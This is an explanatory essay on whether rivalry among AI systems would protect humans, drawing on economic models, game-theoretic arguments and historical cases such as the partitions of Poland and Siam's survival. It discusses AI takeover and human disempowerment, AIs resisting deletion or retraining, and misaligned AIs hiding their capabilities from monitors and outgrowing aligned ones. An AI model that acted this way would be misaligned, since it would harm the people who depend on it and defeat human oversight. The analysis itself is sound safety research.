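States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An automated police force would remove that restraint. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. Ideologies that ruined their own communities have tended to disappear with them. If AIs could also create and pass on ideas, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

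Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AIs make faster decisions, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AIs may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled humans to hire. Companies that benefit from the change can spend some of their profits lobbying for looser rules.

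In a balance of power among AIs, the competition that stops any one AI from seizing power could also speed up the shift of power away from humans. Rivalry pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions to AIs, and a world with several competing AIs has more rivalry than a world with one.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with large oil revenues need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Mohseni also cites research that finds such states less accountable. Norway is an exception, but it was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. But the test is limited, because Norway still needs people to do nearly all its work.

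Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer, while AIs make more of the decisions and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to humans. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They think disempowerment could even end in human extinction.

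### What human work would be worth

Wages would partly determine how poor people became. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. In the long run, nobody in this model earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If an AI needed $30 of computing to replace an hour of a designer's work, no employer would pay the designer more than $30 an hour.

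Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power has other valuable uses. Restrepo suggests that some jobs may stay entirely human, such as those in hospitality and live performance, which the economy can grow without and which may not be worth automating. The cost of computing still limits what these jobs pay.

More surprisingly, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. The proof is a thought experiment in which a small, typical group of workers moves into a zone without AI and produces goods in the old way. There they could produce as much per person as people did before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output, but in a fully competitive economy no such improvement is left to make. This result holds for workers as a group. Particular workers can still lose a great deal, especially if a new AI system suddenly takes over the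 last tasks that only they could do.

Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power grows much faster than the number of people. Restrepo quotes estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs other scarce resources. The zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo expects this to do limited harm, because AI would help to increase the supply of both. People own land as well as their labour, so rising rents could make up for lower wages. That helps people who own land, but a worker who rents a flat could face both lower wages and higher rent.

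Mohseni and Restrepo assume different disagreement points, so they differ on whether humans end up worse off. In Restrepo's model, workers can always go back to their old way of life, with the land and tools it requires, whereas in Mohseni's, humans may lose some of these if bargaining fails. Restrepo's result therefore depends on secure property, and high wages would do little to keep property secure. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working. In Restrepo's future economy their absence would hardly matter, so people could be well paid and still have almost no leverage from striking.

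### Living on capital

People would not need high wages if they could live on what they own, as Hanson's retirees do. Restrepo finds that most income would go to the owners of computing power. Humans own the computers today, and even a tiny stake in an enormous economy could make someone rich. For people who own little, Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

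Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments stay accountable partly because they need their citizens' taxes. If a government instead got its revenue from AI companies and made payments to citizens, people would lose this influence when they most needed it, because they would depend on the government for income.

Private wealth avoids this problem, but the human share of it could still shrink without any theft. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 10 per cent, and both earn 10 per cent a year. The AIs reinvest all their returns, while humans spend half of theirs. After 50 years humans own about 47 per cent of all wealth, and after 100 years about 8 per cent, even though their wealth has grown more than 130-fold.

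Even that wealth might buy less than it seems to. AIs could make entertainment and medicine very cheap but still push up the price of food by outbidding farmers for land and energy. Owners could also lose control of their property while keeping the legal title. Kulveit and colleagues expect that financial markets might become too fast and complicated for people to make informed decisions. A shareholder who relied on one AI to manage a company and on another to explain its accounts would find it hard to tell whether either was acting in the shareholder's interest.

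Owning capital gives humans leverage only if the AIs would lose something by taking it or if someone would stop them. Hanson argues that the law would stop them. Humans could live on income from capital instead of wages, but that income would not protect the capital from being taken.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

Some writers want to use the period when humans are still useful to build peaceful relations with AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. The argument is based on human safety, so it does not depend on whether AIs can suffer.

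Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to resist, and humans who expected resistance would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma with the following invented payoffs. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
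|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **The AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each. A contract in which both promise not to attack would not solve this, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it and the losing side might not survive to sue.

Humans and AIs could, however, make many small contracts that courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. As long as both sides expect to keep trading, neither gains by attacking.

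This calculation gives a distant trade the same value as one today. If future trades were discounted steeply enough, no number of them would be enough, although Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade counted for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300. The discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per trade to make peace worth more than 5,000. A discount that small is quite possible if the two sides make millions of trades a year. But an AI that expected human help to become worthless soon would have much less to lose by attacking.

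How long trade stays worthwhile depends partly on comparative advantage. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She instead hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that is better than humans at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers so that it can use its computing power for more valuable work.

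Comparative advantage gives an AI reason to trade with humans only if humans do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, who can live without them. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply for itself and let humans starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage shows only that human work is worth something to the AI, but that work must be worth more than the resources humans need to stay as well off as before.

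Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain the most capable AIs, which could defeat humans with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trade. Rights matter for AIs of moderate power, which can threaten humans but would risk a great deal by fighting them. Such an AI might use its earnings to become much stronger and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves. Humans could keep an attack risky for AIs by building an off switch that worked some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

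The proposal does not depend on a balance of power among AIs, since its game treats them as one player. It would give AIs a reason to keep peace with humans while humans are still useful, but the objection to the balance of power is about what happens after humans stop being useful.

### Promises made early

If war destroys things that both sides want, some peaceful deal should be better for both. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting and would prefer any deal that gave it more. But in separate work that Mohseni cites, Goldstein argues that two common causes of war are especially likely between humans and AIs. The two sides may misjudge each other's strength, and they may be unable to make credible promises.

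Promises are especially hard to believe when the side making them is growing stronger. Suppose humans can still stop AI development, which would leave them and the AI with 50 units each. If development continues, there will be 1,000 units to share, but by then the AI will be strong enough to give humans only 20, so humans stop it now. If the AI could bind itself now to give humans 200 later, humans would let development continue and both sides would gain.

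The AI has a reason to offer 200 only while humans can still stop it, and once they lose that power it has no reason to offer more than 20. Mohseni therefore advises that, while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI, they build ways to bind AIs to future terms.

An AI that gave human interests enough weight would not need to bind itself, but a moderate weight can make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halt development, leaving both sides worse off, in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI gives human interests no weight, and in 86 per cent if the weight is 0.8. The partly aligned AI already treats humans well, so they have more to lose by letting it become stronger. In this example, the problem disappears only when the weight is just above 0.995.

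Salib and Goldstein also favour acting early, for a different reason. In their game with repeated trade, peace is stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. Humans could reduce that fear by granting rights to AIs that are still too weak to demand them. The offer would be convincing because humans would be giving up some of what such AIs produce when they could have kept it all.

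Giving AIs rights early could also shorten the period in which humans have leverage. An AI that can own property can buy robots and power stations, and each purchase may make it less dependent on people. Mohseni wants humans to track how much AIs still depend on human work, as well as how capable they are. An early agreement could limit what AIs may buy or build until they have bound themselves to later terms.

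The agreement would still have to hold after humans had lost the power to enforce it. Mohseni sees two ways it could. Developers could build the constraint into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment. Or other AIs could enforce the agreement, and humans would then depend on how much weight those AIs gave to human interests.

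## What changes if some of the AIs are on the human side

The objection assumes that no powerful AI values humans enough to defend them. Developers are trying to build AIs that do, and they may succeed with some systems even if they fail with others. How much this would help depends on whether those systems obey the particular people who control them, care about humans in general, or care about humans only slightly.

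### AIs that obey particular people

Suppose A obeys the owners of a company, and B and C each obey a government. If A's owners seize land that belongs to B's government, B and C have the usual reasons to resist. If A's owners seize land from people who control no AI, B and C will step in only if their governments want them to. The balance protects the people who control the AIs, while everyone else is in the same position as all humans in the original argument.

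In Mohseni's model, the stronger side of the bargain is now a group of people, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people". The technical alignment problem also remains, because a very capable AI stays a tool only if its makers have aligned it perfectly with at least some group of humans.

Human controllers may still be a better prospect than AIs with unknown goals, because they have relatives and neighbours who control nothing, and some governments have to stand for re-election. But dictators also have relatives and neighbours, and many dictators still repress people outside the ruling group.

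Spreading control of AI more widely would help. If everyone had an AI assistant, as LeCun expects, everyone would have some protection. But an assistant running on a phone could not defend its owner against an AI running across a company's data centres unless a great many assistants could act together.

### If one AI in ten is aligned

AIs that care about humans in general could protect people who control nothing. Millidge's comparison of misaligned AIs to criminals holds only if there are enough aligned AIs and attack is not much easier than defence. If attack were much easier, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage or even take over, however many aligned AIs there were.

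Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, imagine that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have roughly a ten per cent chance of being safe. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humans will have powerful advocates. They tentatively conclude that humans are safer with many AIs. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether to expect one dominant AI or many.

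Much depends on whether having a tenth of the AIs on the human side is enough to protect humans. The next table assumes that the AIs are equally strong and that each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that most are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 27 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
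| 21 | 89 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |

As the number of AIs grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will defend humans, but much less likely that the defenders could win a fight on their own. The case for many AIs therefore depends on what a minority of aligned AIs can do.

A minority of aligned AIs could be a valuable ally. If two hostile blocs of misaligned AIs each have 45 per cent of the total strength and the aligned AIs have 10 per cent, the aligned AIs can decide the fight and demand safety for humans in return for their support. If the blocs have 60 and 30 per cent, the larger one can win alone and does not need to bargain.

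The aligned AIs would do better if there were no fight. If the AIs divided the universe in proportion to their strength, aligned AIs with a tenth of the strength would get a tenth of the universe, which is far more than humans need to live well. Someone who mainly wants humans to survive should much prefer a near-certain tenth to a ten per cent chance of winning everything in a fight.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about long wars among AIs, in which humans could become civilian casualties even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI could be safer. The thought experiment is also less reassuring if the AIs all come from similar training. They might then all be aligned or all be misaligned, so the chance of having any aligned AI would be only ten per cent, the same as with a single AI.

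The aligned AIs would also have to exist before a misaligned one had won. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI wins outright if it can attack before the second has caught up and built its defences. For example, if the second AI is 30 days behind and needs 5 days to build defences, the first has 35 days to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the first AI would probably be fast enough. In a cyberattack, the attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, which favours the attacker when both sides have few resources. A defender with enough resources to find and repair nearly every flaw may have the advantage. If they are right about the first AI, the outcome they consider safer is the less likely one, so they look for ways to make it more likely.

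### Whether aligned AIs would be outgrown

Millidge thinks competition could eliminate aligned AIs even if many survive at first. An AI that helps humans spends resources on them, while a rival can put everything into copying itself or settling other star systems. The rival would grow faster and end up with more of the universe. Aligned AIs might also change as they learn and influence one another, and Millidge expects nearly all such changes to lead away from human values, even if the changes were random.

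Mohseni models the first of these pressures by assuming that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans a tenth of its resources and keeps the rest. A misaligned variant leaves humans nothing, but monitors may catch it and take part of what it has. The expected sanction is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction the monitors take. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to humans.

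If monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants and take half of their resources, the expected sanction is 0.4. A misaligned variant then keeps 0.6 on average, which is less than 0.9, so it dies out. If they catch only 10 per cent, the expected sanction is 0.05, so a misaligned variant keeps 0.95 on average and spreads.

A sanction can be any loss, such as a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. As long as humans choose which AIs to copy, they can select for alignment, as farmers select for tameness. But Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AIs become more capable, because capable AIs have reasons to hide what they can do.

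The monitors may have to be AIs themselves. If they come from the same population as the AIs they watch, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. The next table again assumes that aligned AIs leave humans 0.1, that monitors take half of an offender's resources, and that detection starts at 0.8.

| Share of AIs that are misaligned | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | What a misaligned AI keeps | What an aligned AI keeps |
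|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 per cent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 75 per cent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.9 |

If fewer than 75 per cent of the AIs are misaligned, the misaligned variants die out, so a population with a clear majority of misaligned AIs could still recover. Above 75 per cent, they take over. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, 90 per cent of the AIs are misaligned from the start, so with these numbers the aligned tenth would gradually disappear.

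The tipping point also depends on how much the aligned AIs leave to humans. If they left only 1 per cent, the tipping point would rise to 97.5 per cent, and the aligned AIs could win even if they made up only a tenth of the total. If they left 30 per cent, it would fall to 25 per cent. As in the argument about law and distrust, a small human share is easier to protect than a large one.

Even if nobody punished misaligned AIs, they might take a long time to displace aligned ones. Suppose that 99 per cent of AIs are aligned at first and give humans a tenth of their income. If misaligned AIs keep all their income and double their resources every period, aligned AIs grow by 90 per cent. The misaligned AIs would then need about 90 periods to catch up. But 44 doublings would raise today's human energy use to the entire output of the Sun, and by then the misaligned AIs would hold only about 9 per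 cent of all resources. Growth might therefore run into physical limits before selection had greatly reduced the aligned AIs' share. These limits would offer humans little protection if misaligned AIs can also win by force, or if whoever reaches distant stars first keeps them.

In Mohseni's own simulation, the timing of the fall in human welfare depends heavily on the speed of selection. At the start, 80 per cent of the AIs give human welfare a weight of at least 0.99, and 1 per cent give it none. The AIs then become steadily more capable and less dependent on humans. Without selection, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way through this transition. This happens 68 per cent of the way through with slow selection and 29 per cent of the way through with fast selection.

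### Why one aligned AI may not be enough

Mohseni also disputes a suggestion by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and coauthors that a single well-aligned AI could be enough to protect humans. Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, each own a third of all resources and all care about humans to some extent, C most of all. When C gives something to humans, A and B also get what they want without giving anything themselves. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has.

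If humans receive a tenth of all resources, C provides all of it, which takes 30 per cent of C's income. A and B contribute nothing, so they grow faster. C's share of the total shrinks, and once it falls below a tenth, C could not provide humans with a tenth of all resources even by giving away everything.

Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources is less aligned than an AI acting alone would need to be, the human share eventually falls to or below the level at which humans are no better off than before AI. The theorem does not imply extinction. It also does not apply if all the AIs are equally and sufficiently aligned, because each can then give humans the same fraction and none falls behind.

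In this part of the model, AIs can give to humans, but they cannot fight for them, punish AIs that give nothing, or agree on how much each will give. A, B and C are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, which AIs that could verify each other's promises might solve by agreeing that each will give its share. The same methods of agreement that could exclude humans when AIs are indifferent to them would then help humans. However, an AI with no concern for humans would have no reason to join, and it would outgrow the others unless they punished it.

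### AIs that care only slightly

Even if strong concern for humans is hard to build into an AI, a trace of concern might be enough to protect them, because humans need so little. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things as fuel, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to stop humans from building a rival AI.

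Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that an AI would give up only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by sparing humans. Most of this loss would come from delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. Humans would spend far more than a trillionth of their income, which is about $100 a year for the whole world, on protecting nature or on honouring gods that most people doubt exist. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences, so an AI could easily end up with some slight concern for the civilisation that made it, and that would outweigh the tiny gain from killing humans.

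Even so, Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die. An AI without rivals loses almost nothing by delaying its expansion by a few days, but in a war between equals, those days could decide who gets most of the resources. An AI might then ruin the climate or seize farmland even if it would prefer to spare humans.

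This is a serious problem for the hope that a balance of power would protect humans. An AI that has already won can spare humans with little sacrifice, but one that fears its rivals might have to sacrifice a great deal to do so. Soares replied that drawn-out fights over resources are unlikely, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If that is right, war is less of a danger, but a lasting balance of power is also less likely.

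The dispute resumed in 2024, when Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argued against the idea that AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth blocks less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind likewise will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it does not have.

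Yudkowsky limits this argument to AIs that do not care about humans. An AI that did care could keep everyone alive on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and would not need a large solar system to do so. His argument therefore does not refute Christiano's, which is about AIs that care slightly. Yudkowsky thinks developers do not know how to make an AI care even that much, and Soares thinks doing so is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

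Yudkowsky also considers undemanding AIs that stop after collecting a few gigawatts. Companies would keep building more ambitious ones because those earn more money. A single ambitious AI could then take the sunlight that all the others left unused.

In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, critics pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, a far larger fraction of his fortune than $77. Defenders answered that Arnault chose the recipients. An AI with something to spare might likewise choose to help older AI models in need instead of humans. Another critic thought humans had a better claim than a stranger asking for money, because humans want only to keep what they already have.

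Another reply is that an AI might care about humans, but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay $1 to keep a person alive. That is enough while air and food are readily available. Once AIs are taking the Earth apart for raw materials, air and food become expensive products. Keeping the person alive then costs more than $1, so the AI lets them die.

"Caring slightly" can therefore mean two things. An AI might set aside a billionth of its resources for humans, a budget that would grow as the AI became richer. Or it might put a fixed, low value on human survival, and sparing humans would stop being worthwhile once the resources they used could produce something the AI valued more. Christiano's figures fit an AI with a budget. Mohseni's result that an AI with insatiable goals needs nearly perfect alignment assumes something closer to a fixed value.

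An AI might also care about humans in a way humans would hate. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI will care a little about something like humans, but expects such an AI to replace humans with an improved imitation. People who preserve wild nature might similarly change it to suit their own tastes, perhaps by removing the suffering of animals. Soares counts such a replacement as killing humans, so he and Christiano disagree partly about what counts as survival. Another commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent.

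Slight concern for humans is more likely than strong concern to survive competition among AIs, because an AI that gives humans only a billionth of its resources grows almost as fast as one that gives them nothing. But such an AI would not use up much of its resources fighting a war for them. A powerful AI that cares strongly about humans might protect them from the others, whereas slight concern would protect them only if nearly every AI that could harm them had it. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of caring slightly, the chance that all of them did would be 12 per cent.

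An AI that cared slightly about humans might instead pay the others to leave the Earth alone, since the Earth would be worth little to them. But if it were known to pay, other AIs could threaten humans just to collect the money.

### Making humans, states, firms and AIs check one another

Some proposals give humans and their institutions a part in the balance instead of relying on how much AIs care about people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. Each actor can have economic or physical power, accepted authority, control over information, and influence over how people interpret it. The paper proposes arranging these powers so that no actor can dominate, as the American constitution divides power between branches and levels of government.

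Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list checks on AI like those in the table's second column. The last column adds what each check would need to work.

| Who checks AI | Examples | What humans would have to retain |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refusing to use it, resisting it through unions | Work or custom that AIs or their owners still need |
| The state | Laws, bans, nationalisation, kill switches | Physical control of data centres, and officials who can act without AI |
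| Businesses | Ownership, control of training data, limits on capability | Enforceable property rights, and staff who understand the systems |

According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, AI has a weakness here because its authority depends on people delegating their judgement to it, and they can take that judgement back. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. After a public outcry over how the algorithm treated students from disadvantaged schools, the government switched to teachers' assessments.

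The reversal was possible because teachers who knew the students were still there to grade them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that organisations tend to rebuild their procedures around an AI system until removing it would be very disruptive. An organisation that wanted to remain able to stop using the system would have to keep people who could do the work without it, even when that cost more. An AI with physical power, such as a robot army, also depends less on borrowed authority, because it can act without anyone's consent.

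Several of the proposed safeguards are meant to take effect before power becomes entrenched. Emergency uses of AI would end automatically unless someone renewed them, and independent boards could revoke permission for them. Governments would track which actors were gaining which kinds of power and intervene when agreed warning signs appeared. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues designed the safeguards for liberal democracies, where courts and elections already limit the powerful.

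None of the listed checks is between one AI and another, so the proposal does not depend on AIs restraining each other. It would also make humans monitors from outside the AI population, a role Mohseni considers important. If aligned AIs left humans a tenth of all resources and human monitors could take half of an offender's resources, the monitors would have to catch more than one in five misaligned AIs to stop such AIs from spreading. They would have to maintain that rate as the AIs became better at hiding, and they would need enough force to take resources from an AI that refused to give them up.

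## What great-power balances did for weaker peoples

Rival states have held each other in check for centuries, and weaker peoples have usually lived beside or between them. What happened to those peoples is the closest thing to field evidence on whether a balance of power among AI systems would protect humans. The evidence is only observational. Nobody placed countries between rivals at random, writers tend to choose the cases that suit them, and disease, distance and luck affected every outcome. But history can at least show whether a balance among strong states has held while a weaker people lost everything, and what bargaining power the peoples that kept something had.

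### How three powers divided Poland

In the mid-eighteenth century, Europe had five great powers of roughly equal strength. Each expected the others to combine against it if it grew too strong. Poland, then joined with Lithuania in a very large state, lay between three of these powers: Russia, Prussia and Austria. A single member of the Polish parliament could block any law, so the country struggled to reform its government or its army.

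Many Polish nobles believed that this weakness kept them safe because their neighbours gained from a weak buffer that kept rival armies apart, and several French and English diplomats agreed (Schvéd 2021, *The First Partition of Poland*). But Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the veto because it made Poland easier to exploit.

Russia then won a series of victories over the Ottoman Empire. Austria felt threatened by the Russian gains, and Frederick II of Prussia did not want to be caught in a war between the two. According to EBSCO's *Partitioning of Poland*, Frederick's solution was for Russia to take part of Poland instead of the Ottoman provinces on the Danube, and for Prussia and Austria to take shares of Poland to balance Russia's. The three powers signed a treaty in August 1772.

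When the powers could not stop one state from taking a weak neighbour's land, the others claimed a gain of similar size. Schvéd calls this partition diplomacy. Agreeing on the shares beforehand was less damaging to the powers than fighting over them. In the farmland example, A does the same when it divides the land with B and C.

The next table gives the approximate area that each power took, in square kilometres.

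| Partition | Russia | Prussia | Austria | People who came under new rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92,000 | 36,000 | 83,000 | About 4.5 million |
| 1793 | 250,000 | 58,000 | 0 | About half of those who were left |
| 1795 | 120,000 | 55,000 | 47,000 | About 3.4 million |

German History in Documents and Images estimates that Poland lost almost a third of its land and about a third of its people under the first treaty. EBSCO says it lost half of its people.

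The three rulers did not want the partition equally. Frederick was proud of having "seized opportunity by the forelock" and looked forward to collecting tolls on the Vistula, the river that carried Poland's trade. Maria Theresa of Austria called the partition "a blot on my whole reign" in a letter reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*. She had refused many times, but another refusal might have led to war with both Russia and Prussia, and she could expect no help from France or England. An AI that would rather spare humans but fears its rivals could face the same choice between joining them and risking a fight with them.

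Poland tried to strengthen itself in 1791 by adopting a new constitution that abolished the veto. Russia and Prussia treated the reforms as a threat, sent in troops and took more than half of the remaining land, even though Prussia had signed an alliance with Poland in 1790. After a national uprising in 1794, the three powers divided what was left. Poland had been useful as a buffer only while it was weak, so it could not build up its defences without losing the protection it had.

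The balance worked well for the three powers, which did not fight each other over Poland. Britain and France objected to the partitions but did nothing to stop them. Most Poles lived on under foreign rule, and Poland became independent again after the First World War, 123 years after the final partition. The partitions thus disempowered the Poles but did not wipe them out. The nobles lost the most power, since most peasants were serfs who had had little under Polish rule either.

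### Rules for claiming Africa

Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to discuss Africa. Most were European, and the others were the Ottoman Empire and the United States. No African state took part.

Most of Africa's borders came from later treaties between pairs of European states, not from the Berlin Conference. The conference mainly set rules for how the powers should treat each other's claims. A state that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. Traders from every country could use the Congo basin. The rules made it less likely that a race for African territory would start a war in Europe.

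John Kasson, an American delegate, suggested that claims should also rest on the voluntary consent of the people living on the land. The conference did not adopt this, but it promised to watch over the survival of the African population and to improve its living conditions.

That promise had little effect in the Congo. Around the same time, the powers recognised the territory as the private possession of King Leopold II of Belgium. His agents forced people to collect rubber, and they took hostages, burned villages and killed those who resisted. Historians disagree about how many people died, but the number may have run into the millions. None of the governments that had signed the promise intervened with force. Missionaries and journalists campaigned against Leopold, the British consul Roger Casement published a damning report in 1904, and Belgium took the colony away from him in 1908. Public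 sympathy helped end Leopold's rule, but this took more than twenty years and left the Congo a Belgian colony.

Europeans controlled perhaps a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. Rivalry sped this up, because a government that waited risked another claiming the land first. African rulers had armies, trade goods and local knowledge to bargain with, and some played one European power off against another. But once the powers recognised each other's claims, a ruler in territory claimed by France could no longer expect British help. In 1890 the powers also agreed to restrict the sale of modern firearms across much of the continent.

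Ethiopia was the main exception. Emperor Menelik II obtained rifles and artillery from France, Russia and Italy, and in 1896 he used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa. Rivalry between the powers protected Ethiopia by giving it several suppliers of weapons. The weapons were effective because Ethiopia had a large army that could use them. Italy conquered the country forty years later with aircraft and poison gas, while the other members of the League of Nations imposed only weak sanctions.

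### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, was the only country in South-East Asia that no European power colonised. Britain held Burma to the west and much of Malaya to the south, and France held Indochina to the east. Neither wanted a long border with the other, and Britain already dominated Siam's foreign trade, so it had little to gain by ruling the country.

The balance did not protect all of Siam's land. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France took the territory east of the Mekong, most of which is now in Laos. Siam had hoped for British help, but Britain advised it to accept the loss. In 1896 Britain and France agreed not to send troops into Siam's central river basin without each other's consent. Siam was not a party to this agreement, which did not cover the land further east or the Malay Peninsula. Siam gave up western Cambodian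 provinces to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

Siam's own government also did much to keep the country independent. An 1855 treaty opened Siam to British trade, limited its import duties to 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from its courts. King Chulalongkorn later replaced many local lords with salaried officials and hired advisers from several countries, so that no single power controlled his administration. European governments that wanted order and trade could get both without taking over the country. Siam recovered some authority over French and British subjects in return for the land it gave up in 1907 and 1909, but it did not regain full control of its courts and tariffs until the late 1930s.

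Siam's bargaining power came mainly from what Britain and France would each lose if the other took the country. That power shrank in 1904, when the two empires settled their main colonial disputes. They still kept their promise about the centre of Siam, perhaps because neither had much to gain by breaking it.

Siam stayed independent while Poland was partitioned, and three differences might explain why. Siam faced two rival powers and Poland faced three, and in the coalition models a small party can be essential between two equal rivals but not among three. Poland also bordered its neighbours' homelands, while Siam lay thousands of kilometres from London and Paris. Finally, Britain and France had plenty of other land to take. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

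### The Iroquois lose their alternative

The Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, were a confederacy of five (later six) nations in what is now New York State. In the summer of 1701, they made peace with France at Montreal and renewed their ties with the English at Albany. For much of the next half-century, most of them stayed neutral between the two empires.

The Iroquois had only a few thousand fighters at most, but they lived along the routes between the Hudson River, the Great Lakes and the French settlements on the St Lawrence. Either the British or the French would have been in serious trouble if all the Iroquois had joined the other side. So both empires competed for their goodwill by giving them cloth, guns and gunpowder, sending blacksmiths to mend their tools and weapons, and offering them better terms of trade.

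The Iroquois lost this position when Britain defeated France. Hundreds of their fighters joined the British army that captured the French fort at Niagara in 1759, helping to defeat the power that had given them an alternative to Britain. The French surrendered Montreal in 1760 and gave up Canada in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on gifts and limited the supply of gunpowder because he saw no further reason to pay for friendship.

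The weaker side could still win concessions by fighting. In 1763 many Native nations, including the Seneca, the westernmost Iroquois nation, attacked British forts and settlements. The war strengthened the case for limiting settlement, and Britain banned colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains. It also went back to giving presents to Native nations. But the colonists often ignored the ban, and Britain could not or would not enforce it.

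A new rivalry began in 1775, when the American colonists rebelled against Britain. This time the confederacy split. Most of the Oneida and Tuscarora helped the Americans, while most of the other nations helped the British. American troops burned about forty Iroquois towns in 1779. Britain then handed the land to the United States in the 1783 peace treaty, which did not mention the Iroquois. Within a few decades the Iroquois had lost nearly all their land in New York, including much of the land of the nations that had helped the Americans.

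This is one of the better cases for hoping that a balance of power among AI systems would protect humans, since the balance between France and Britain gave a small confederacy real influence for about sixty years. It also shows a danger in strengthening one side. If humans helped one AI defeat another, they might be rewarded well and then find that the winner no longer needed their help.

### How often states die

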